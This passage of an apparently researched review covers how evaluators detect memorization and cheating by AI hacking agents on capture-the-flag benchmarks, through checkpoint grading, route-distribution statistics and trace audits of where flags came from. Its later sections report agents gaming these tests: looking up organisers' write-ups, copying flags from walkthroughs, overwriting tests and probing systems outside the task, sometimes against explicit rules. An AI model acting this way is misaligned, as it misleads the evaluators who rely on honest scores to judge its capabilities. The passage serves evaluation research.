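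In "maze", a program treats each character of the input as a knight's move on a chessboard, and the solver has to visit all 64 squares. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost certainly failed this challenge, although Shao and colleagues introduce it as one the model solved. Flash ran a few basic checks, never took the program apart and scored 0 on every criterion. In the paper's results table, none of the seven models solved "maze", and Flash solved 11 of the 16 reverse-engineering challenges without it, which matches the reported 68.8% success rate. A success with nothing in common with the expert's solution would be an important case, but this run should not count as an example of an undocumented route.

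The third run, "1black0white", is the QR code puzzle mentioned earlier. The expert read the numbers as binary, drew them as black and white pixels and scanned the result. DeepSeek V3 missed the binary clue but still recognised that the numbers formed an image, and wrote a script to draw it. It then tried two scanning tools, but neither worked in the restricted environment. The run scored 0.75 on every criterion. Shao and colleagues call this challenge solved too, but they report that the agent never got the flag, and their table shows that DeepSeek V3 solved none of the forensics challenges. The high score is still reasonable, because the agent did most of what the expert did.

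### Checkpoints in DeepRed

A write-up can also supply a list of milestones. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepRed, a test set of ten vulnerable machines. It breaks each machine's public write-up into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold, and scores agents by how many they complete. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the highest average, at 35%.

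The checkpoints record outcomes, so an agent gets credit for reaching a milestone with any tool, but loses credit if it skips one. Suppose the checkpoints are to find a service, recover a password, log in, open a command shell and become root. An agent that exploits a flaw in the service to get a shell directly, then becomes root, would miss the password and login checkpoints and score 60% despite taking over the machine.

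Al-Kaswan and colleagues state that each of their machines has a single solution path, in which case this problem would not arise. They also acknowledge that a write-up may describe only one of several workable routes, and recommend a separate series of checkpoints for each. They saw no alternative routes when they graded runs by hand, but this is limited reassurance. No agent captured a root flag in their preliminary tests, and agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, so the runs provide little evidence about other ways to finish.

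On a machine with only one route to the solution, every solver must pass the same checkpoints, so completing them is not evidence of memorization. DeepRed's web search filters out known write-ups, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some were in the models' training data.

### Reliability of model judges

DeepRed provides some evidence of how well a model can do this grading. Four human raters labelled 60 traces, with two raters for each. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

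kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human raters averaged 0.78. On Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for more than two raters, they scored 0.82.

The automatic grader uses one model to summarize the trace and another to decide which checkpoints the agent completed. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tried twelve combinations. The best used Gemini 3 Flash for the summary and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and its kappa with the human raters was 0.72. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, this means the grader and the raters agreed on about 89% of labels. That kappa may be slightly too high because they chose the combination using the same human labels.

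The summary mattered a great deal because a judge cannot recover evidence that the summary left out or distorted. With GPT 4.1 Nano's summaries, the same Claude judge had a kappa of only 0.38. With Grok 4.1 Fast's summaries, all four judges had negative kappas, from −0.11 to −0.33, so they agreed with the humans less often than chance would predict.

CTFJudge also works from summaries, and Shao and colleagues do not report checking its scores against human graders. They warn that rewording the criteria can drastically change the scores. DeepRed's 0.72 does not show how accurate CTFJudge is, because deciding whether an agent got a password is simpler than rating its adaptability.

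Summaries are a bigger problem for detecting memorization than for measuring progress. A summarizer might reduce "created an account with this odd username" to "created an account", which is accurate but removes the best clue. An evaluator who uses a model to summarize runs should have it extract exact names, values and skipped steps first, and should keep links to the original trace.

### Competence or memory

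CTFJudge treats closeness to an expert's write-up as a sign of competence, but in a test for memorization it is grounds for suspicion. Claude 4 Sonnet's perfect score on "slithery" could mean that it reasoned like an expert or that it remembered a solution to a challenge from 2020. Shao and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro's higher index reflects more structured and human-like reasoning, but better recall of the write-ups could also raise the index.

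A low score is also ambiguous. The agent may have taken wrong steps, found its own route, or submitted a memorized flag without carrying out the attack.

To judge whether an agent worked out its route or remembered it, an evaluator needs to know how often an agent that hadn't seen the solution would take the same route, and whether the agent being tested had a reason for each step when it took it. On "slithery", Claude read the program's code before it planned the bypass, so the trace contains a reason for its choice. This is consistent with Claude working out the route itself, although an agent that remembered the solution might also read the code first.

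0x4rt3mis's script for Falafel shows what acting on prior knowledge can look like. It logs in as admin with a working password without first extracting the hash that would suggest one. If an agent did the same without any earlier clue, its success would be hard to explain except by recall, lookup or a very lucky guess.

PentestGPT v2 extracted the hash and failed to crack it, but then queried its knowledge base about hashes that begin this way. The query returned general documentation on PHP's loose comparisons. Deng and colleagues had kept Hack The Box walkthroughs out of that knowledge base, though they acknowledge that the models may have seen public ones in training. They tested both agents with the same frontier models, so PentestGPT presumably had access to any memory of Falafel too, yet it still got stuck on cracking.

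PentestGPT v2 did not log in as the second user, which is weak evidence of memorization. That user's account contains a hint about "juggling", the usual name for the trick, and the only write-up that skips the login is by someone who already knew the answer. But the hash alone gave PentestGPT v2 enough to search for.

The agent's record on new machines also makes it more plausible that it derived its route on Falafel rather than remembering it. Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2 in a Hack The Box season from May to August 2025, when the machines had no public walkthroughs. It completed 10 of the 13, including two of the three rated hard, so it could probably have worked out Falafel too. But the model could still have remembered on Falafel what a hash of that form meant.

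## Comparing the spread of routes over repeated runs

One successful run shows which route an agent took, but not whether it would take that route again. Running the agent many times against the same machine shows how often it takes each route, which is called its route distribution. An agent that remembers a published route should keep returning to it, while one that works out its own attack might find different ways in. Researchers first tried this reasoning on written answers, where repetition was an unreliable sign of memorization. Attack routes are harder to interpret because agents can repeat a route for several other reasons.

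### Repetition in written answers

Dong and colleagues based a test called CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) on the idea that repetition is a sign of memorization. It needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on a commercial model whose training data and internal probabilities are secret.

The tester first asks a question with randomness turned off, so that the model always picks the most probable next token, which is a word or part of a word. This answer is the reference. The tester then turns some randomness back on, collects more answers and measures the edit distance, in tokens, between each one and the reference. If ρ(d) is the share of answers at distance d, then:

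peakedness = ρ(0) + ρ(1) + … + ρ(α × l)

Here l is the length of the longest sampled answer, capped at 100 tokens, and α is 0.05. If the longest answer reaches 100 tokens, a near-copy is therefore an answer at most five edits from the reference. CDD classifies the question as leaked if peakedness exceeds 0.01, so one near-copy among 50 samples is enough, since it gives a peakedness of 0.02.

The threshold can be this low because long texts rarely repeat by chance. Dong and colleagues estimate that if a model gives each token it writes an average probability of 0.95, two samples have about a 0.5% chance of sharing the same 100 tokens. To measure the effect of a leak, they trained CodeLlama, a model for writing code, on the test problems once, which made identical answers more than 20 times as common.

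The test of CDD used four models with extra training on programming or school mathematics problems, repeated up to 20 times. In some cases, different correct solutions replaced the original ones. CDD then classified 2,224 cases by whether a given model had trained on a given problem. Its accuracy was 71.5% on programming and 70.6% on mathematics, compared with 56.3% and 65.6% for the most accurate alternatives.

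A companion method, TED (Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution), is meant to correct a model's score for memorization. It discards every sample within two token edits of the reference, removes duplicates from the rest and scores what remains. Dong and colleagues report that TED substantially reduced the inflation in contaminated models' scores.

### From tokens to techniques

An evaluator can apply the same method to attacks by replacing tokens with technique-and-target labels. CDD has two versions that use different references, and they become quite different tests when applied to routes.

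| Reference | What the test measures for routes | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| The known answer | How often the agent follows the published route | Recall of a write-up that the evaluator has not found |
| The model's own most likely answer | How often the agent follows its own usual route, published or not | Whether the usual route came from a write-up |

By default, Dong and colleagues compare runs with the model's own answer rather than the tester's copy of the solution, because the training data may contain a different version. For attacks, both measures are worth reporting. If an agent takes the same unpublished route in 19 of 20 runs, its agreement with its own usual route is 95% and its agreement with the write-up is zero. Recall of that write-up is then a poor explanation for the agent's consistency.

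Turning off random sampling isn't enough to find an agent's most likely route. As *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains, small differences in what tools return can send runs in different directions even if the model always picks the most probable token. For example, a single scan timeout may make an agent attack a different service. The most common route across all the runs is a practical substitute for the reference.

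CDD's settings also don't transfer to routes. Five percent of a 12-step route is less than one step, so only identical routes would count as near-copies. The 1% threshold would flag almost every agent, because short sequences often repeat. If an agent had a 95% chance of choosing the same label at each of 12 steps, it would produce the same route 54% of the time. The target also forces some steps, which makes repetition even more likely.

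The choice of labels affects how consistent an agent appears. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent uses its tools from the arguments it gives them, such as a filename or a search term. It hypothesizes that the order is much more consistent than the arguments. If that holds for hacking agents, technique labels will make most of them look repetitive, while the arbitrary names and values that could reveal recall will vary more.

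Comparing whole routes also mixes real choices with forced steps. *GraphACM* (2026) offers a way to avoid this by matching equivalent situations across runs and comparing what the agent does next. On Falafel, for example, an evaluator could take every run in which the agent had extracted the admin's password hash and count how often it next tried to crack the hash and how often it looked for a way to bypass the login. These counts give a distribution for that single decision rather than for the whole attack.

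TED is riskier to adapt. Suppose an agent breaks into a machine in 15 of 20 runs, always by the only route that works, and fails in a different way in each of the other five. Removing the runs that took the most common route would leave only the failures, and the agent's score would fall from 75% to zero even if the agent had never seen a write-up. The two-edit margin is also too wide for routes. PentestGPT v2's run on Falafel was one edit from a published solution, and two edits could be the difference between attacking a website and attacking a file server. After the documented route is removed, a success among the remaining runs still shows that the agent has another way in, but those runs don't give a corrected score.

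### Twenty runs on two machines

Suppose an agent attacks two practice machines 20 times each, one with a published write-up and one unpublished. The agent takes its most common route in 19 of 20 runs on the documented machine and in 12 of 20 on the unpublished one.

Entropy measures how spread out the routes are:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of runs that took a particular route. Entropy is zero if every run takes the same route and 1 bit if the runs split evenly between two. If all the less common routes are counted as one category, entropy is 0.29 bits for the documented machine and 0.97 bits for the unpublished machine. Grouping the routes this way hides some of the spread. If the eight runs that took less common routes on the unpublished machine split evenly between two routes, its full entropy would be 1.37 bits.

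Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. Across both machines, 31 runs took the most common route and nine did not. If those nine fell at random among the 40 runs, they would split between the machines at least as unevenly as one and eight, in either direction, about 2% of the time (two-sided p ≈ 0.02), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Even twenty runs on each machine give imprecise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the most common route's share is roughly 76% to 99% on the documented machine and 39% to 78% on the unpublished one. With only ten runs on each, even if the agent took the most common route ten times on the documented machine and six times on the unpublished one, the p-value would be about 0.09. The test also assumes that the evaluator decided in advance which route to count. Choosing the most common route after seeing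 the results tends to exaggerate its share, especially if the agent uses several routes often. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the route from a few trial runs and excluding those runs from the comparison.

Even a very small p-value would show only that the agent was more consistent on one machine than on the other, not why. The documented machine might have only one workable way in, or an obvious clue that points every solver to the same weakness. If publication had no effect, the agent would still be more consistent on the documented machine in about half of such pairs. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the difference between these two machines, but they would not rule out these explanations.

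Testing more machines would provide evidence about documented machines in general instead of one example. Suppose an evaluator matched ten documented machines with ten unpublished ones of similar difficulty, and the routes were more concentrated on the documented machine in nine pairs. If the two machines in each pair were equally likely to have the more concentrated routes, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. The two groups could still differ in other ways, since documented machines are usually older and may rely on better-known techniques.

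### Contamination without repetition

Varied answers do not show that a model was never trained on the solution. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, trained small models of 70 to 410 million parameters on mathematics and programming problems, then tried to detect that training with CDD and simpler methods. Sela varied how many times each model was trained on the problems and how much of the model the training could change.

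Sela counts accuracy above 55% as better than chance. In 27 comparisons using the largest of these models, CDD exceeded 55% in only seven, while perplexity, a measure of how low a probability a model assigns to a text, exceeded it in 26. CDD did badly even though Sela chose CDD's threshold to suit the test data. When each leaked problem appeared only once in the training data, CDD's accuracy was between 50% and 53%, about the same as guessing, even though the model was trained on that data three times.

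CDD worked only when training had made the model produce nearly the same answer every time. In one set of tests on school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 50% when the leaked problems appeared once in the training data, 59% with five appearances and 92% with ten. The perplexity method was 75% accurate with one appearance and 100% with five, so the models had learned something from the leaked problems well before they started to repeat the answers.

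Larger models memorize more, so these accuracy figures may not apply to the models behind current hacking agents. But an agent could also learn from a write-up without repeating it. It might remember that the weakness is in the login page and then exploit that weakness differently in each run. Its routes would look varied even though memory had saved it most of the search. Perplexity could reveal that the model had seen the write-up, but calculating it requires the model's internal probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get. Even then, it would not show that the agent used the write-up.

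Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them closer to the models in modern agents. They trained four such models, each on half of the questions from six mathematics and science tests, along with worked reasoning. They then checked whether ten detection methods, including CDD, could distinguish those questions from the other half.

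They measured this by the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen seen question a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 50% for guessing. CDD averaged between 50% and 56% on the four models, although the training had raised the models' average test scores by 3 to 12 percentage points. The models had become more confident on both seen and unseen questions, so confidence no longer distinguished the two. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned ways of reasoning that carried over to similar questions, instead of memorizing particular chains.

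In another experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated ordinary models and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. After reinforcement learning on clean questions, the performance of one detector, which measures how well a model predicts an answer, fell from 75% to 61%, but the models kept most of their inflated scores. Wang and colleagues traced this decline mainly to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much any one answer can change the model. When they removed clipping, detection hardly declined.

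Reinforcement learning also made the models' outputs less varied in general. If it does the same to hacking agents, they may follow a narrow set of routes even on machines that nobody has written about. This is a good reason to compare each model's spread of routes with its own spread on unpublished machines, instead of using a fixed threshold for every model.

### Repetition without contamination

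The habits mentioned earlier can also make an agent repeat a route. *CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) measured these habits by sorting agents' web requests into ten families of attack, such as injecting database commands or bypassing a login. In 180 of the 630 sessions, the agents could choose their own approach. The table gives the average entropy of each agent's choices, the share of its attempts that went to the most-used family in a session, and its success rate. An agent that divided its attempts evenly among all ten families would have an entropy of 3.32 bits.

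| Agent | Entropy (bits) | Share of the most-used family | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.61 | 32% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.38 | 35% | 26% |
| GLM 5.1 | 2.20 | 45% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 1.65 | 51% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.12 | 67% | 32% |

Changing the prompt altered these patterns less than changing the agent did. A simple classifier could identify the agent from its pattern 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Agents spent many attempts on families that rarely worked, so success does not explain their preferences. GPT-5.2 Codex's attempts were the second most concentrated, and it had the lowest success rate.

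In the other 450 sessions, Lim and colleagues told the agents which family to concentrate on. The agents followed this instruction more closely when they already favoured that family, and every agent's average success rate fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. Lim and colleagues do not identify where the preferences come from. They may come from training, in which case memory of write-ups in general could have helped to form them. But an agent could take the same route in 19 of 20 runs either because it has a general preference for one kind of attack or because it recalls the solution to that particular machine.

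These results concern families of attack rather than complete routes, but agents also tend to find the same specific weakness again. *MobileCybench* (2026) had agents attack mobile applications twice under the same conditions. In 42 of the 44 cases where both attempts succeeded, the agents exploited the same vulnerabilities both times. Memorization could explain this result, but so could a flaw that is much easier to find than the others.

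The software around the model also affects how widely it searches. Deng and colleagues found that PentestGPT explored an average of 3.2 lines of attack per machine and went 12.4 steps before changing direction. PentestGPT v2, which estimates how difficult each line of attack is, explored 7.8 and changed direction after 5.1 steps. They also analyzed 200 failed runs by five older agents, including PentestGPT, and attributed 16% to premature commitment, in which an agent pursues one path and misses easier ones. An agent designed like PentestGPT could therefore repeat the same few routes across runs because it rarely looks for alternatives.

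Easy tasks may produce repetition too. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up facts in several documents. The agents had only three tools, yet they averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question. Models answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, compared with 41% to 65% where they used four or more.

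Difficulty explained much of this relationship, because easier questions led to both correct answers and consistent behaviour. Questions that took more steps also produced more varied sequences. A short, easy machine will therefore tend to produce less varied routes than a long, hard one, whether or not it has a write-up. The questions come from a public dataset, so memory may also have contributed to the consistency that Mehta observed. But consistency did not always mean that the model knew the answer, since on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, it used at most two sequences and was usually wrong.

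Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, also matters. Mehta repeated 20 of the questions at different temperatures. The table shows the average number of different action sequences in five runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
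| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Llama and GPT-5 varied even at a temperature of zero, while the other two models produced the same sequence in every run. A faulty setting can have an even larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical sequences in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the service Mehta used did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also included a second sampling setting. After Mehta added that setting, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences in ten runs. An evaluator who missed the problem could have mistaken the repetition for almost perfect recall.

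### Repeated attacks on one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) is the closest study to a test of route distributions. Erdem had four models attack the same machine 100 times each. The machine had a website open to database injection, a remote login with a weak password and a file server that anyone could enter. Erdem labelled each turn with its stage of the attack and divided the number of different stage sequences by the number of runs. A result close to 1 means almost every run followed a different sequence of stages.

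With the same target, the same prompt and a temperature of 0.3, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98, qwen2.5-coder 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.48. These scores differ so much that no single level of concentration could indicate memorization in all three models.

The measure is also sensitive to small differences. Two sequences can differ only because one run spends an extra turn on the same stage, which is a poor reason to count them as separate routes. GPT-4o-mini had 98 different sequences in 100 runs, but it attacked the file server first in 82 of those runs. The model would therefore seem highly varied if an evaluator counted sequences, but fairly predictable if they recorded only its first target.

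Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest score, 0.28, even though it ran at a temperature of 1.0. This may be partly because overloaded servers cut short 39 of its runs, many after about three turns. Runs that end so early have little chance to differ, so including these failures would make Claude look more repetitive than it was.

Erdem's set-up also shaped the routes. The prompt named the tools to use and listed the stages of the attack, and the software prompted a model to move on after three turns at one stage of exploitation. How much of the conversation each model could see may also have affected its route. Qwen, which kept its full history, tried a password from the file server on the remote login in 57% of runs. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only recent messages but took more turns, did so in 49%. Claude and Gemini, which also saw only recent messages, never did. Erdem could not separate the effect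 of the models from that of the set-up, but an agent that can no longer see a password is less likely to take a route that depends on it.

Erdem did not test for contamination. None of the studies described here looks for memorization by comparing route distributions on documented and unpublished CTF challenges, and possibly no published study does yet.

Such a study would need the same model, software, prompt and temperature on every machine, with a fresh copy of the machine for each run. The agent should also start each run without notes from earlier ones. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends treating repeated runs as a single campaign and counting all the different vulnerabilities they find, with or without memory between runs. That is a sensible way to measure an agent's usefulness, but in a test for memorization, shared notes could make the agent repeat a route it had worked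 out itself in the first run, or avoid one it had already tried.

The evaluator should record failed runs as well, but set aside those that ended because of a technical fault. It would also help to choose machines known to have more than one workable route, since an agent with only one route available cannot show a preference.

Testing an older model, trained before the write-up appeared, would give better evidence of memorization than the newer model's figures alone, because any feature that makes a machine's main route attractive was there for the older model too. Suppose the older model takes the published route in 60% of runs on the documented machine, and its own most common route in 60% of runs on the unpublished one. For the newer model, the figures are 95% and 65%. The share has risen by 35 percentage points on the documented machine and by only 5 on the other, so a general increase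 in consistency does not explain 30 points of the rise. But the newer model may have become better at the technique that the documented machine requires. To separate that from memory, the evaluator would have to change the machine itself.

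## Audits of traces to find where flags came from

Before changing a machine, an evaluator can check the trace for direct evidence of where the agent got its answer. If the flag first appears on a web page the agent has just downloaded, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate how often an agent that hadn't seen the solution would have taken the same route. Flags are easy to trace because they are exact strings that a program can search for. Routes are harder because an agent can follow one from memory without writing that it remembers it.

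### How CTF-Abacus finds the source of a flag

Milner and colleagues automated the check in a system called CTF-Abacus. They ran six models on 240 challenges from Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and Cybench, making 1,435 attempts in total. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All six models worked inside D-CIPHER, a framework in which a planner sets the strategy and one or more executors run the commands. Each attempt could cost at most $3.

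CTF-Abacus merges the planner's and executors' records into one timeline of steps, each consisting of an action and its output. A language model labels each step with a technique and one of five phases of a penetration test, from preparation to what an attacker does after breaking in. The system then locates the flag's first appearance, its submission, and the exploitation act, which is the first step that actually attacks the target.

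Ordinary code can find the flag's first appearance and its submission by searching for the flag's text. It also records whether the flag came from the environment, an external source or the agent's own reasoning. Identifying the exploitation act takes judgement, so a model does it. The model also reads the agent's reasoning, and disregards test flags, output from the surrounding software and flags that the agent recalled. On the *Cybench* login site, for instance, reading the source code and finding the dummy flag should not count as an attack, but sending a value of the wrong type in place of the one-time code should.

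| Where the flag first appears | Attack before it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The target's output | Yes | Genuine solve |
| The target's output | No | Undemonstrated exploit (exposure) |
| An external source | Not considered | Looked up |
| The agent's reasoning | Not considered | People decide between derived, recalled, leaked, guessed and unclear |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every run, which guards against a judge favouring agents from its own model family. Security researchers judged 92 of the runs again without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve verdicts and 86.7% of the undemonstrated-exploit verdicts. An automated check of how well the labels fitted the traces gave an average score of 98.3 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence than the human review because models from the judges' own families did the scoring.

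People also reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. They found that the agent had worked out the flag in 115 cases, which it could do by decoding a short string without running a program, and had recalled it in nine. Of the other three flags, one had leaked from the context of the run, one was a lucky guess, and one had an unclear origin.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

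Milner and colleagues excluded 47 runs that they could not evaluate. In the rest, agents recovered 1,056 flags. The table gives the results based on Claude's labels. The counts for executed attacks and lookups were calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack carried out against the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
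| Exposed by the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows make up the 16.2% of flags supported by neither an attack nor a verified derivation. These figures contain some error. If the researchers' rates of disagreement held across all runs, they would dispute about 50 of the 770 attacks and 20 of the 151 exposures.

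Exposure was nearly nine times as common as recall and lookup together, so most of the unearned flags did not come from published solutions. The evaluator can fix exposure by repairing the challenge. Unsupported flags made up 8.6% of recoveries on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench, which also had the lowest recovery rate of the four sets. Many of the flags that agents recover can therefore be unsupported even when a test is hard.

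Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean no change, and −0.06 on the Hack The Box challenges. This scoring is strict because it also gives no credit for the 115 flags that agents worked out in their reasoning.

Dropping a few bad challenges would not solve the problem. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 of the 240 challenges. In a third of those 196, some models earned the flag and others did not, even counting derivations as earned. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

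Milner and colleagues also looked for a quicker test that did not need the whole timeline. They tried a keyword check on the command that produced the flag, but it could not distinguish unsupported recoveries from those backed by an attack, matching 29.0% of the former and 28.2% of the latter. The same command can appear in both. For example, listing the readable text in a program is a normal way to start analysing it, but sometimes that text contains the flag.

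Summary features of whole runs did little better. The best of them ranked an unsupported recovery as more suspicious than one backed by an attack only 61.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.617), compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups did differ on average. Agents wrote a script to solve the challenge in 35.7% of the supported recoveries and only 12.2% of the unsupported ones. But most of the supported recoveries also lacked such a script, so its absence is weak evidence about a single run.

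### Recalled flags and recalled routes

The clearest example of a recalled flag is the run mentioned earlier in which DeepSeek V4 Pro stated the flag of "msc_7", a "well-known" InterCode-CTF challenge, without having the program it needed. The agent had correctly worked out that it should run the program and ask for its help text. When the download failed, it searched the local system and found only empty files. Nothing it received contained the flag or enough information to calculate it.

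Claude Opus 4.8 made the lookup mentioned earlier while working on "back_to_the_past", a *Cybench* web challenge. The intended route is to download the site's public version-control folder, go back to an earlier version and read a file that the owner later removed. The agent found no trace of the site on the local network, then turned to the organisers' write-up.

In both runs, a fault had cut the agent off from its target, which made the source of the flag easy to identify. If the download in "msc_7" had worked, DeepSeek could have run the program and read the flag in its output, and the trace might have looked like an ordinary solve by an agent with no prior knowledge of the challenge.

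CTF-Abacus cannot tell those two agents apart, because it works without reference solutions and checks only whether the agent attacked the target before the flag appeared. The 72.9% is therefore the share of flags that agents obtained by an attack, and the share for which they worked out the attack themselves may be smaller. The count of nine covers only recalled flags, so any number of the 770 executed attacks could have followed recalled routes.

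Giving the auditor a write-up helps it identify unintended solutions. CAISI found that its reviewer models often mistook legitimate solutions to CTF challenges for unintended ones, because challenge authors hide flags in so many ways. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI supplied the intended solution, since they could then notice when an agent had departed from it. But a recalled route usually matches the intended one, so a reviewer looking for departures will miss it.

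An auditor with a write-up could instead check whether the agent showed the understanding that should come before each step. Benkraouda and colleagues divide reverse engineering into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. They use code to check for stages that leave a mechanical trace, such as building a program to solve the challenge. They use a model to judge whether the agent understood the program's logic and stated the conditions that a correct input must meet. The model gets a short account of the solution, without the flag, and is not told whether the run succeeded.

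This check was designed to find where agents get stuck, but it could also identify runs worth a closer look. If an agent builds a working solver without ever stating what the input must satisfy, it may have remembered that part of the solution, or it may have worked it out without writing it down. An agent that remembers a good write-up could also reproduce the explanation along with the steps, and would then pass this check too.

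### How often agents look up solutions

Looking up a solution leaves much better evidence than recalling one, because the agent has to send a request and receive a reply. CAISI searched the logs of its earlier *Cybench* evaluations for solves that used an online solution. It found three by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that begin a Hack The Box flag and submitted the result in its next turn.

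To find these cases, CAISI had several models read each trace alongside the write-up and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that the agent had cheated. It counted cases whose ratings averaged at least 5, and people confirmed each successful one. CAISI warns that the system could have missed others.

Lee and colleagues added a web search tool to D-CIPHER. The new agent began each problem with one search and could then open pages that looked useful. It solved 24.07% of the problems from NYU CTF Bench, compared with 12.59% for the original D-CIPHER. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag, and in the other eight it retrieved a write-up and used it to solve the problem.

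Those 71 attempts could account for the whole improvement. With three models and 180 problems, the percentages correspond to 130 solves with web search and 68 without, a difference of 62. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the attempts led to a solve that the original agent would have missed, so some of the gain may have come from ordinary research.

In one example of such research from their logs, the agent was working on a 2023 challenge called "target_practice". It searched for common types of CTF challenge and read a general guide, then found a function in the program that prints the flag and made the program jump to it. The original D-CIPHER solved the challenge the same way without searching. The search does not count as lookup because it did not supply a solution to this challenge. Both agents took the same route because the flag-printing function made it the obvious one.

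*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, reports far higher figures. In the study, 22 models from seven providers had tools for searching the web and reading pages. Each model attempted 23 medium-difficulty *Cybench* tasks under three prompts. One prompt had no rule about cheating, another forbade looking up the solution or reading the flag from the test software, and the strictest listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

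Without a rule, the agents succeeded in 210 runs, and 78 of those successes (37.1%) involved cheating. Every model cheated or tried to except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which solved none of the tasks. Only two of GPT-5.4's ten successes were clean. Five tasks accounted for 40 of the 78 cheated successes, and no model solved any of those five cleanly without a rule.

Kouremetis and colleagues also summarize an earlier audit, the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues. That study examined 464 successful *Cybench* traces. In 16 of them (3.4%), agents had searched for public write-ups or overwritten tests.

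The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tasks. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The rates count attacks on systems outside the task as well as searches for solutions. AISI treats them as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

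### Why the rates differ

The studies measured different things, as the table shows. The rate for CAISI is Kouremetis and colleagues' estimate, since CAISI published only the counts.

| Study | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solves that used an online solution | All logs | About 0.3% |
| Milner and colleagues | Flags that first appeared in an external source | Recovered flags | 0.8% |
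| Meerkat | Solves by searching for write-ups or overwriting tests | Successful traces | 3.4% |
| AISI | Any attempt at a forbidden or out-of-scope action | All runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Any forbidden search or probing, successful or not | All runs without a rule | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Successes that included any such action | Successful runs without a rule | 37.1% |

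Kouremetis and colleagues' 506 runs included 78 cheated successes, or 15.4% of all runs. Comparing the two studies by share of all runs narrows the gap, but this rate is still about 50 times CAISI's.

Some of what remains comes from how cheating is defined. Kouremetis and colleagues count a search query as cheating if it combines the name of a contest with details of the challenge, even if the search returns nothing. A success labeled as cheated could therefore be one in which the agent found nothing useful and then solved the task itself. *Feyospace-v1 (2026)*, a paper on training models for security work, instead allows its auditors to report a leaked answer only when a response or file in the trace contains the answer or equivalent material. They may not infer cheating from a web address, or from a statement such as "I remember this task" without other evidence.

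Counting search queries is a sensible way to measure whether agents obey instructions, but to find out where a flag came from, an evaluator needs to know what those queries returned. A rule that requires the answer to appear in a response or file would still miss "msc_7", where the flag came from the model itself.

Agents can reach the web without a dedicated search tool. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents such tools, but CAISI's agents found the walkthroughs with their command-line and Python tools. The standard version of D-CIPHER, which Milner and colleagues used, also has no search tool, but at least one of its agents could reach a public repository.

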